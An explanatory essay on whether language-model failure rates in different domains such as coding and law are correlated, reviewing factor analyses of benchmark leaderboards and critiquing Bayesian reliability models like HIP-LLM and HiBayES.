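# Do language-model skills form separate dimensions, and do failures in different domains go together?

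## What does it mean for failures in two domains to be correlated?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write responses to requests. People use the same model to write software, check contracts, solve mathematics problems and answer medical questions, and they want to know how often it will make mistakes. Developers and testers estimate this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark usually covers one kind of work, so an estimate for the model as a whole has to combine results from several kinds. The right way to combine them depends on whether a model that fails often at one kind of work is likely to fail often at another.

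People use "correlated failures" for at least four things: scores that go together across many models, an assessor's linked beliefs about one model's failure rates in two domains, outcomes of single tasks that go together even when those rates are already known, and failure rates that move together when a developer changes the model. Because of these different meanings, two positions in published work contradict each other less than they seem to. Some statistical models of reliability treat coding and law as separate skills, so that failures in one are no evidence about failures in the other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), however, found that a single underlying variable accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

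### Failures, failure rates and reliability

A domain is a broad class of tasks, such as coding, and a subdomain is a narrower class inside it, such as data-science code in Python. A failure is a task on which the model's result does not meet the scoring rule, so the number of failures depends on the rule. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 257 short Python problems. The model solved 47.1% when only the first attempt counted and 49.4% when one success in three attempts was enough.

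The failure rate is the probability that a given model fails a task drawn at random from a domain. Someone has to choose how often each kind of task is drawn, and that choice can change the rate a great deal. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for the probabilities with which different kinds of task occur in real use. In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 91% of the questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and on about 55% of those in RACE-H, a set of school reading exams. Its success rate would be about 87% for a user whose tasks resemble BoolQ nine times in ten and RACE-H the rest of the time, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

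Reliability over n tasks is the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without a failure. If the failure rate is p and each task is a separate draw, like a coin flip, then

$$R(n) = (1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of twenty clean tasks in a row is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

### Three models and two domains

Take three invented models with the following failure rates.

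| Model | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% |
| B | 20% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 38% |

One model is worst at both coding and law, and another is best at both. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.99. This is correlation across models, and the evidence for it is a leaderboard that scores many models in both domains.

Without models A and C, we can't calculate a correlation. Model B fails 20% of coding tasks and 25% of law tasks, but a correlation coefficient measures how two quantities vary together, and neither of these rates varies. Testing B on a thousand tasks in each domain would estimate both rates quite well, but it still wouldn't give a correlation, because no coding task corresponds to a particular law task. If we paired the tasks by their order in the two lists, shuffling one list would give a different "correlation" each time. A correlation between the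 two rates requires a population of models, a change to the model, or an assessor who is uncertain what the rates are.

Within model B, failures on different tasks can still be independent. The chance that it fails both a given coding task and a given law task is then 20% times 25%, or 5%, and its chance of failing the law task remains 25% after it fails the coding task. The same can hold within A and within C, and a correlation of 0.99 across the three models is not evidence against independence within each one.

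Statisticians often explain patterns across models with a latent dimension, or factor, which is an unobserved variable, such as general ability, that they infer from the correlations between scores. If a factor fully explains a set of scores, little correlation should remain after controlling for it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) checked this for pairs of questions within single benchmarks. The average correlation that remained after controlling for each model's ability was 0.004 in HellaSwag, a test of everyday plausibility, and 0.002 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because each pair came from a single domain, the result doesn't show whether coding and law need one ability or two. Different models also often fail on the same question, which is a separate kind of correlation. On one leaderboard, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that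 when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### What an assessor believes about two rates

Suppose an assessor receives one of the three models, chosen at random, without knowing which it is. Before seeing any evidence, the assessor assigns each model a probability of one third. Under this prior, they expect a failure rate of 21.7% in coding and 23.7% in law.

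The assessor runs one coding task and the model fails it. Model C fails such tasks eight times as often as model A, so the failure is evidence for C. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives revised probabilities, called the posterior, of 8% for A, 31% for B and 62% for C. The expected failure rate in law therefore rises from 23.7% to 31.7%, though the assessor has not run any law tasks.

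The model itself has not changed. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't be certain how it will land, which is uncertainty in the world. Not knowing whether the coin is fair is uncertainty about the world, and enough tosses will remove it. In the example, the dependence between failure rates comes from the second kind of uncertainty, so it disappears once someone reads out the missing label.

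Littlewood and Rushby were writing about safety systems with two parts, of the kind that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One part is complex and surely contains faults; the other is so simple that it may contain none. If assessors knew the true probability that the complex part fails on a given occasion, and the true probability that the simple one is imperfect, they could multiply the two and get a safe upper bound on the chance that the whole system fails. They don't know the true values, so they have to average the product over everything they consider possible. Littlewood and Rushby point out that beliefs about the two values will not generally be independent, and then the product of the averages is the wrong answer. The same algebra covers coding and law. With p for one failure rate and q for the other,

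$$E[pq] = E[p]\,E[q] + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$$

where E is the average over the assessor's beliefs and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rates go up and down together in those beliefs. For the unlabelled model the product of the averages is 5.1%, the covariance adds 1.7 percentage points, and the chance of failing one task in each domain is 6.9% after rounding.

A single failure in one domain is still weak evidence about the other. In this set-up, the coding and law rates correlate at 0.99, but one coding outcome and one law outcome correlate at only about 0.10, because chance mostly decides each outcome.

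An assessor can use a leaderboard to decide how strongly to link the two rates, provided they regard the model they are assessing as one more draw from the population on the leaderboard. Often they know more than that. If they already know that the model is about as good as B, the wide gap between A and C is no longer relevant. They then need the correlation between coding and law among models of similar quality, which could be much lower. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, builds links of this kind into the estimate through partial pooling, which estimates related quantities together and pulls each towards their common mean. A low score on one reasoning benchmark then lowers the estimate for another.

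### Outcomes when the rates are known

An assessor who is given the label knows both of model B's failure rates exactly. If each task also starts in a fresh session, with no memory of the last, a coding failure usually has no way to make the next law task more likely to fail. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume fresh sessions for this reason. They treat whether one failure affects the next task separately from dependence between failure rates, because an assessor's beliefs about two rates can be linked even when every task is an independent draw given those rates.

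When tasks share a session, an early error can make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models carry out long tasks turn by turn and planted errors in the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this held for larger models too. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answer can bias its answer to a different question later in the same conversation, even when nobody asks it to be consistent. So a coding error early in a session could plausibly worsen the answer to a later legal question. The evidence for this effect across domains is indirect, because the planted errors and later mistakes in the first study belonged to the same long task.

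A fault in the machinery that runs the model can also make failures go together, even when the tasks don't share a conversation. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, and the answers got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who landed on a wrong server was likely to stay there for follow-up requests. Suppose that model B fails twice as often on a wrong server (an invented figure), that 16% of users land on one, and that each user brings a coding task and then a law task to the same server. The overall failure rate in law is then 29%, but among users whose coding task has just failed it is 32%. The calculation is the same as for the missing label, except that the hidden fact is now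 the server, and the failures are independent once we know which server answered.

Dependence between outcomes can greatly change reliability over n tasks without changing the failure rate. With a 5% failure rate and independent tasks, 36% of twenty-task sessions have no failures. If instead every task failed in one session out of twenty and no task failed in the others, 95% of sessions would have no failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues studied the effect of memory by running 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session and measuring how the stored conversation grew. But they represented the resulting dependence by raising the assumed success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. This tests the effect of a higher average success rate, not of failures clustering in particular sessions. Detecting clustering requires records of which tasks shared a session, a server or an hour, and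 ordinary benchmark scores average over those details.

### Rates that move when the model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, and they also change a model's settings without retraining it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium, and users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent (Anthropic, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Because the complaints were about a coding product, they don't show whether less reasoning also hurts legal work, though it probably does.

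A change to a model can shift its coding and law failure rates in the same direction or in opposite directions. Suppose that B's developer retrains it on more code, and its coding failure rate falls from 20% to 15% while its law failure rate rises from 25% to 28%. The correlation across the three models is still 0.91, even though B's two rates moved in opposite directions.

People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) use this example in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* to warn against reading patterns between people as patterns within a person. They also describe simulations in which every individual varied over time along two, three or four dimensions, while a single factor adequately fitted the differences between individuals. Similarly, a single factor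 could fit the differences between models on a leaderboard even if each model's performance varies along several dimensions.

Before-and-after tests of real updates suggest that performance in one domain sometimes gets worse while others improve. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics, and repeated each question ten times. Meta's Llama improved by 1.6 percentage points overall from version 3 to 3.1, and Alibaba's Qwen improved by 2.8 points from version 2.5 to 3. Llama got better in three subjects but worse in physics, where only 66 questions clearly improved for every 100 that clearly deteriorated. Qwen got better in three subjects but worse in law, where 80 questions clearly improved for every 100 that clearly deteriorated. The Qwen result is less reliable because randomly shuffling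 the version labels could produce as many deteriorated questions as Cacioli counted for that pair.

Losses of individual answers don't show whether failure rates in different domains move together, even though there are many more answers than failure rates to study. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied answers that were right before an update and wrong after it, and found them in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. But a domain can gain more right answers than it loses, so its failure rate can fall despite the losses. Losses in every domain are therefore compatible with failure rates that rise together, fall together or diverge.

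Larger systems also change unevenly between versions, even on skills more alike than coding and law. *AutoLab* (2026) tested models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus kept a strong score of 0.88 on developing machine-learning models but fell to zero or close to it on programming graphics chips, and its overall score was lower than that of its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 Plus. Xiaomi's MiMo improved at model development from one version to the next but got worse at graphics-chip programming. Most people would call both skills coding, so domain labels may be a poor guide to which failure rates rise and fall together.

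## Why do some reliability models treat domains as independent?

HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models), a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, turns benchmark results into an estimate of reliability over n tasks. It links failure rates within a domain, so tests of basic Python affect the estimate for data-science Python, but it doesn't link them across domains. HIP-LLM takes its layered structure from the UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES, which links domains very tightly, although the HIP-LLM paper describes the two methods as alike on this point.

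### From test results to a reliability estimate

HIP-LLM has three levels: the whole model, its domains, and the subdomains inside each domain. Write θ with the subscript ij for the success rate, which is one minus the failure rate, in subdomain j of domain i. An assessor runs N tasks in that subdomain, each in a fresh session, and counts C successes. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin:

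$$C_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N_{ij},\ \theta_{ij})$$

To link the subdomains, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat their success rates as draws from a single beta distribution, which belongs to a flexible family of curves over the numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(\mu_i\nu_i,\ (1-\mu_i)\nu_i\big)$$

Here μ is the expected success rate in the domain, and ν, the concentration, measures how closely the subdomains cluster around it. If the assessor knew both, the best estimate for a subdomain would be

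$$\frac{C_{ij}+\mu_i\nu_i}{N_{ij}+\nu_i}$$

The concentration therefore works like a number of extra tasks on which the model scored exactly the domain's average. Suppose that the average is 70%, the concentration is 20, and the model solves 4 of 10 data-science problems. The estimate is (4 + 14) / (10 + 20), or 60%, rather than the raw 40%. If the model had solved 400 of 1,000, the estimate would be 40.6%. This is called partial pooling, and it means that the fewer results a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from the rest of the domain.

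In practice the assessor knows neither the domain's average μ nor its concentration ν, and has to put a prior on each. HIP-LLM uses a Beta(a, b) distribution for μ and a Gamma(c, d) distribution, which covers all positive numbers, for ν. Results from one subdomain then change beliefs about μ, which changes the estimates for the other subdomains.

The method is called "imprecise" because the assessor supplies an interval for each of a, b, c and d, since few assessors could defend exact values. The software repeats the calculation for many combinations of values, and the result is a band instead of a single curve. In one example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor thinks that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, which they translate into values of a from 8 to 18 and of b from 2 to 4. These intervals also allow prior means well below the assessor's range. The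 prior mean is a / (a + b), so it is 67% when a is 8 and b is 4.

Two weighted averages lead from the subdomains to the whole model:

$$\theta_i=\sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}, \qquad \theta=\sum_i W_i\,\theta_i, \qquad R(n)=\theta^{\,n}$$

Each weight in Ω is the share of a domain's use that falls in one subdomain, and each weight in W is the share of total use that falls in one domain. Together, these weights make up the operational profile.

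Since θ is uncertain, the expected reliability is the average of θ to the power n over the assessor's beliefs about θ. This can differ a lot from the best estimate raised to the same power. For example, with a single domain, a uniform prior, and 8 successes in 10 tasks, the expected success rate is 75%, and 0.75 to the tenth power is 5.6%. But the expected probability of ten successes in a row is 12.4%, because the high success rates that the data still allow contribute most to the average. Expected reliability therefore depends on the spread of the assessor's beliefs about θ as well as their centre, and that spread depends partly on whether the domains are linked.

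### Where independence enters

Each domain in HIP-LLM has its own average and its own concentration, with separate priors. Coding results therefore have no route to the law estimate, and a thousand coding failures would leave it exactly where it was. To get from the domains to the whole model, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues multiply the separate posteriors together (their Theorem 3):

$$\Pr(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m \mid \text{all results})=\prod_{i=1}^{m}\Pr(\theta_i \mid \text{results in domain } i)$$

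Theorem 6 uses the same product to give the reliability of the whole model over n tasks. Both theorems list independence between domains as an assumption.

If an assessor starts by assuming that a model's failure rates in different domains are independent, test results on that model can't overturn the assumption. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the results given those rates. Each task belongs to one domain, so that probability is a product with one factor per domain. If the prior is also such a product, so is the posterior. Even if the model failed every coding task and every law task, the assessor would still treat its failure rates in those domains as independent.

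Inside a domain the situation is very different. The HIP-LLM equations imply that, before any tests, the success rates of two subdomains in the same domain have the correlation

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+(a_i+b_i)\;E\!\left[\dfrac{1}{1+\nu_i}\right]}$$

In their experiments, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let a and b range from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. With those intervals, the correlation within a domain, such as between basic Python and data-science Python, can be anything from about 0.04 to about 0.93. The correlation between domains, such as coding and law, is fixed at exactly zero, which is odd for a method meant to express doubt about priors.

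### The reasons given for independence

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that coding relies on symbolic reasoning and handling syntax, while law relies on understanding narratives and interpreting norms. They add that these skills draw on largely separate training data and representations (the internal patterns a network uses to encode information). If so, failures in one domain would provide little information about failures in the other.

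They introduce this as "one possible example of justification" and leave users to decide what counts as a domain. But their introduction makes the stronger claim that effects across domains are minimal, and their discussion calls the competencies and training sources substantially distinct. They cite no measurements of skills, representations or training data to support these claims. They also concede that the true dependencies are more complex than the model, and say the simplification keeps the model tractable.

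All three premises can be tested, but the conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were true. The assumption is about what an assessor should believe, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues stress. A developer might sell two separate networks, one for code and one for contracts, that share no training data. Both will probably be good if the developer has plenty of computing power, clean data and good engineers, and bad if the developer lacks these. An assessor who doesn't know which kind of developer built the pair is in the same position as with the unlabelled model earlier. Failures by the coding network are therefore still some evidence about the contract network, though separate skills might make that evidence weaker.

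If users think that two domains depend on each other, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest making them subdomains of a new, "synthetic" domain, where partial pooling will link them.

This works well when each of the two domains has only one benchmark. Suppose instead that coding contains basic Python and data-science Python, and law contains contracts and case law. HIP-LLM has no fourth level, so the user could put all four subdomains side by side in the new domain. The model would then link basic Python as closely to contracts as to data-science Python, which is implausible. The user could instead pool the results into one count for coding and one for law, but this gives up the separate estimates for each subdomain and mixes the tasks in the benchmarks' proportions instead of the user's own. A model with a fourth level would avoid both problems, but the user would have to derive it.

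Regrouping also can't express every pattern of dependence. An assessor might think that mathematics is closely related to coding, and coding to law, but that mathematics and law are barely related. HIP-LLM would have to put all three in one group with equal links. And because the formula for ρ always gives a positive value, no grouping can represent a suspicion that whatever made a model good at code made it worse at law.

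Most assessors could run a model that pools a handful of domains, so computing demands are not a strong reason to treat domains as independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that their software's running time grew in proportion to the number of domains. When they tested up to 40 subdomains per domain, running time grew more slowly than the square of the number of subdomains, and memory use peaked at about 314 megabytes, well within an ordinary laptop's capacity.

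### What the experiment can test

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The coding domain consisted of MBPP (short Python problems) and DS-1000 (data-science problems that use libraries such as pandas). The reasoning domain consisted of the reading tests BoolQ and RACE-H. They had no usage records, so they set the weights by dataset size, which gave reasoning 85% of the total.

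The experiment can't test whether domains are independent, because the software analysed each model separately and treated domains as independent, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues didn't fit a version with linked domains for comparison. The experiment also has no law tasks, so it doesn't cover the paper's own example.

Their table of scores can't show whether the domains are independent either. Averaged over the two benchmarks in each domain, the four models scored between 45% and 47% in coding and between 73% and 87% in reasoning. The correlation between the two averages is 0.97, which would suggest that the domains are not independent, but most of it is due to one low score by GPT-4o on RACE-H. Without GPT-4o, the correlation falls to 0.45. Chance alone could easily produce the small spread in coding. The table and the written description of the plots also differ on which model did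 worst on DS-1000 and on RACE-H, so the ranking of the models is not usable evidence.

In the same paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used a simulation to compare HIP-LLM with simpler methods. They chose the true success rates of four subdomains, which gave an overall rate of 58.6%, and generated between 100 and 1,000 artificial results for each subdomain. With the correct operational profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. HiBayES gave 57.5%, and a method with no pooling gave 57.8%. With this much data, whether a method linked the success rates made little difference to its central estimate. The simulation doesn't show whether real domains are linked, because its success rates were fixed, not drawn from a population in which they could be correlated.

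### HiBayES pools across domains

The HIP-LLM paper likens its independent domains to those in HiBayES. But Luettgau and colleagues, who developed HiBayES, object that comparisons of models "often treat each domain independently". They argue that ignoring correlations within and between domains leads people to overstate one model's advantage over another in a particular domain.

Their worked examples are consistent with the complaint. In the first they estimate the success rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. Both domains draw their log-odds from one normal distribution:

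$$\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\bar{\mu},\ \sigma_{\text{domain}})$$

The mean is common to coding and reasoning, and the assessor learns about it from both. The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. Each model k has an overall level, and each of its domains i departs from that level by a random amount, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution:

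$$\text{domain}_{ki}=\text{model}_k+\sigma_{\text{domain}}\,z_{ki}$$

Another equation of the same form links each domain to its subdomains. Poor results in coding lower the estimate of the model's overall level, which lowers the estimate for reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues describe both examples as partial pooling across domains, so the HIP-LLM paper is wrong about its predecessor on this point.

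The strength of the link depends on the priors. In both examples the assessor is very unsure of the common level, with a standard deviation of about 1 in log-odds, but expects the domains to depart from it by only about 0.1. These priors imply a correlation of about 0.99 between coding and reasoning before any tests. Much of this correlation comes from the assessor's uncertainty about how well models in general do on the benchmarks. If the assessor already knew that, the correlation in the second example would drop to about 0.5, because the assessor expects models to differ from each other about as much as domains do.

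The HiBayES priors are very informative about the gap between domains, although Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call them non-informative. A spread of 0.1 in log-odds means that coding and reasoning scores should usually be within a few percentage points of each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, and the pooled estimates matched those scores because thousands of results outweighed the prior. A rough calculation suggests that with only twenty coding tasks and a similar score, the prior would have pulled the coding estimate most of the way towards the reasoning estimate. An assessor who copied these priors for a small test could therefore rate a model that is weak at coding as a good one, which is a worse mistake than not pooling at all.

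HiBayES includes a tool that scores statistical models by how well they should predict new data, and it could compare models that pool domains with models that treat them separately. Luettgau and colleagues didn't use it for that comparison. They used it to test whether extra reasoning effort helps models complete tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and found that it does. Two domains would be too few to learn much from, since the spread between domains has to be estimated from the domains themselves.

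Luettgau and colleagues list better estimates of correlations between domains as future work. They ask, for instance, whether a model's score on college computer science questions predicts its success in hacking challenges better than its philosophy score does. They mention such correlations again as a possible extension in a summary for the institute's website. In both HIP-LLM and HiBayES, the strength of the link between domains comes mostly from the priors the researchers chose, with one group choosing zero and the other a value close to one.

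### A separate hidden state for each domain

HIP-LLM applies only to tasks in fresh sessions. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model to extend HIP-LLM to long conversations. In this model, the system is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own success rates, and after every task the system stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. When the system stays in a state with low success rates for several tasks, it produces a run of failures.

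They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the same four benchmarks, keeping each domain's tasks in one continuous conversation. For Claude's reasoning session, they chose a model with three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state was at least 93% likely to persist from one task to the next. For Claude's coding session, a model with one state predicted best, which is equivalent to ordinary HIP-LLM with independent outcomes.

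The evidence for the three states is thin. On results held back from the fitting, the three-state model gave the actual outcomes a probability only about 1.2 times as high as the one-state model did. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also shuffled Claude's reasoning results, which should break up any runs of failures, but the 95% interval for reasoning stayed about as wide, at 23 percentage points instead of 22. In a simulation where outcomes were independent, the hidden Markov model gave an interval more than five times as wide as HIP-LLM's. The wide intervals may therefore come mostly from the extra states and not from memory in the conversation.

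HIP-LLM treats the failure rates of different domains as independent, and the extension does the same for sequences of outcomes. Coding and reasoning each have their own hidden state, and the two states evolve independently even within a single conversation. In the extension, if a coding task goes wrong and the conversation enters a bad state, the chance of failing the next legal question doesn't change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention a single state shared by all domains as an alternative, but they prefer separate states because these are simpler and easier to interpret. The earlier paper instead justified independence by pointing to the domains' distinct skills and training data. The extension's experiment couldn't have detected a shared state, because the researchers cleared the conversation between domains.

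The figure for the whole model also has a different meaning. HIP-LLM averages the domains' success rates and then raises the result to the power n, but the extension calculates reliability over n tasks within each domain and then averages:

$$R(n)=\sum_i W_i\,R_i(n)$$

Suppose that a model succeeds on 90% of reasoning tasks and 70% of coding tasks, that use is evenly split, and that conversations have no effect. With the HIP-LLM formula, the chance of succeeding on ten out of ten tasks is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. With the new formula, it is the average of 35% and 3%, or 19%. The 19% figure is right for someone who picks a domain at random and stays in it for all ten tasks, but too high for someone who switches domains from one task to the next. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that their figure doesn't cover switching, and they leave both switching and dependence across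 domains to future work.

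## Do scores in different domains rise and fall together across models?

HIP-LLM assumes no link between domains, and HiBayES assumes a very tight one. Since 2023, about a dozen research groups have used leaderboards to measure how closely scores in different domains correlate across models. Nearly all the correlations they found are positive, and most are large. The groups disagree more about how many underlying abilities are needed to explain the correlations, with answers ranging from one to eight.

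### From a table of scores to factors

The raw material is a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Researchers first standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that hard and easy benchmarks count equally. Factor analysis then treats each score as a weighted sum of a few factors, plus a part that is specific to the benchmark. For model i and benchmark j, with C factors,

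$$z_{ij} = \lambda_{j1}f_{i1} + \dots + \lambda_{jC}f_{iC} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here f is the model's level on a factor and λ is the benchmark's loading, which measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The specific part, ε, covers noise and any skill that no other benchmark in the table requires. The method assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, so the factors have to account for all the correlation between benchmarks. If the factors are also uncorrelated with each other and each has a variance of 1, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is

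$$r_{jk} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lambda_{jc}\,\lambda_{kc}$$

Suppose there is only one factor, and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on it and a law benchmark has a loading of 0.8. Their scores would correlate at 0.72. The factor would account for 81% of the variance in coding and 64% of the variance in law, and the rest would be specific to each benchmark. In practice, researchers start from the correlations and search for the loadings that best reproduce them. They then name each factor after the benchmarks that load most heavily on it.

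Many studies use principal component analysis instead. It finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across models, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each, so it reports higher percentages of variance explained. If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, a single factor accounts for 50% of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for 60%. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied both methods to the same table, and the rankings on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

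Either method can produce as many dimensions as there are benchmarks, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. Each dimension has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for, with one benchmark's variance counted as 1. The Kaiser rule keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a dimension should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. But with a limited number of models, even unrelated benchmarks correlate a little by chance. With 60 models and 44 unrelated benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be around 3. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this by generating random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeping only the dimensions whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding ones from the random tables.

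### The early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which balances how well the factors fit the data against how many there are, suggested three factors. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance.

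Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are not monolithic, but two of their factors, comprehension and reasoning, correlated at 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.73. The interval is wide because 29 models are very few for 27 tasks. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly.

A year later, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on their twelve tests all correlated positively, with a mean of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking different mental tests. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor with four group factors beneath it, borrowed from research on human intelligence, but that structure didn't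 give a usable solution. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but this fitted badly. They settled on a general factor that accounts for 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and their shared format probably raises the mean correlation. But short tests are noisy, which lowers it. Among the six shortest tests, with about fifty questions or fewer, the mean correlation was 0.63. An assessor wants the correlation between true failure rates, which noise doesn't affect, so noise makes published correlations too low for this purpose.

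*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance across eight benchmarks, and the first three accounted for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third was mostly programming. The sample included CodeLlama and StarCoder, which were trained specially on code. A separate programming dimension is easier to detect when some models are much better at code than at everything else, so a sample of general-purpose models might not have shown one.

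### Larger and newer tables

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". It then calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and not on the size of the gaps between them. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up has the figures the wrong way round, but Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms this order.)

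If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means a model that beats another on a coding benchmark will also beat it on a mathematics benchmark about 75% of the time. The figure would be about 80% for two coding benchmarks and 50% for uncorrelated benchmarks, so whether two benchmarks belong to the same category makes only a small difference.

Individual correlations in this table are much less reliable than the medians, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose results cover many years of models, since old and new models differ on almost any task.

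Several newer studies also found, as Epoch AI did, that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied factor analysis to scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. Parallel analysis supported keeping only that factor. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it, so any two of them correlate at 0.58 or more if the one-factor model is right.

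Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested whether benchmarks are independent. They compared six possible statistical structures, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. The structure that gave each benchmark its own factor, unrelated to the others, fitted the correlations worst. Its error index was 0.09, against 0.06 for a single general factor and 0.05 for a general factor plus one specific factor per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues call the assumption of independent benchmarks untenable. Even their more flexible structures underestimated how strongly answers to questions from different benchmarks correlate.

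Yet the independent model predicted held-out answers about as well as the best alternative. Each benchmark probably had enough answers to estimate a language model's ability on it without using the others. Strong links between benchmarks can therefore add little to a prediction when data are plentiful, as in the HIP-LLM simulation.

The same study also found that, once the general factor was removed, models set up to take instructions in a chat format did better on the specific factor for following instructions but worse on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. HIP-LLM can't represent a negative link like this one.

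Other analyses find smaller dimensions besides the dominant one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark shown had a positive weight on it. The second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It had positive weights on simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

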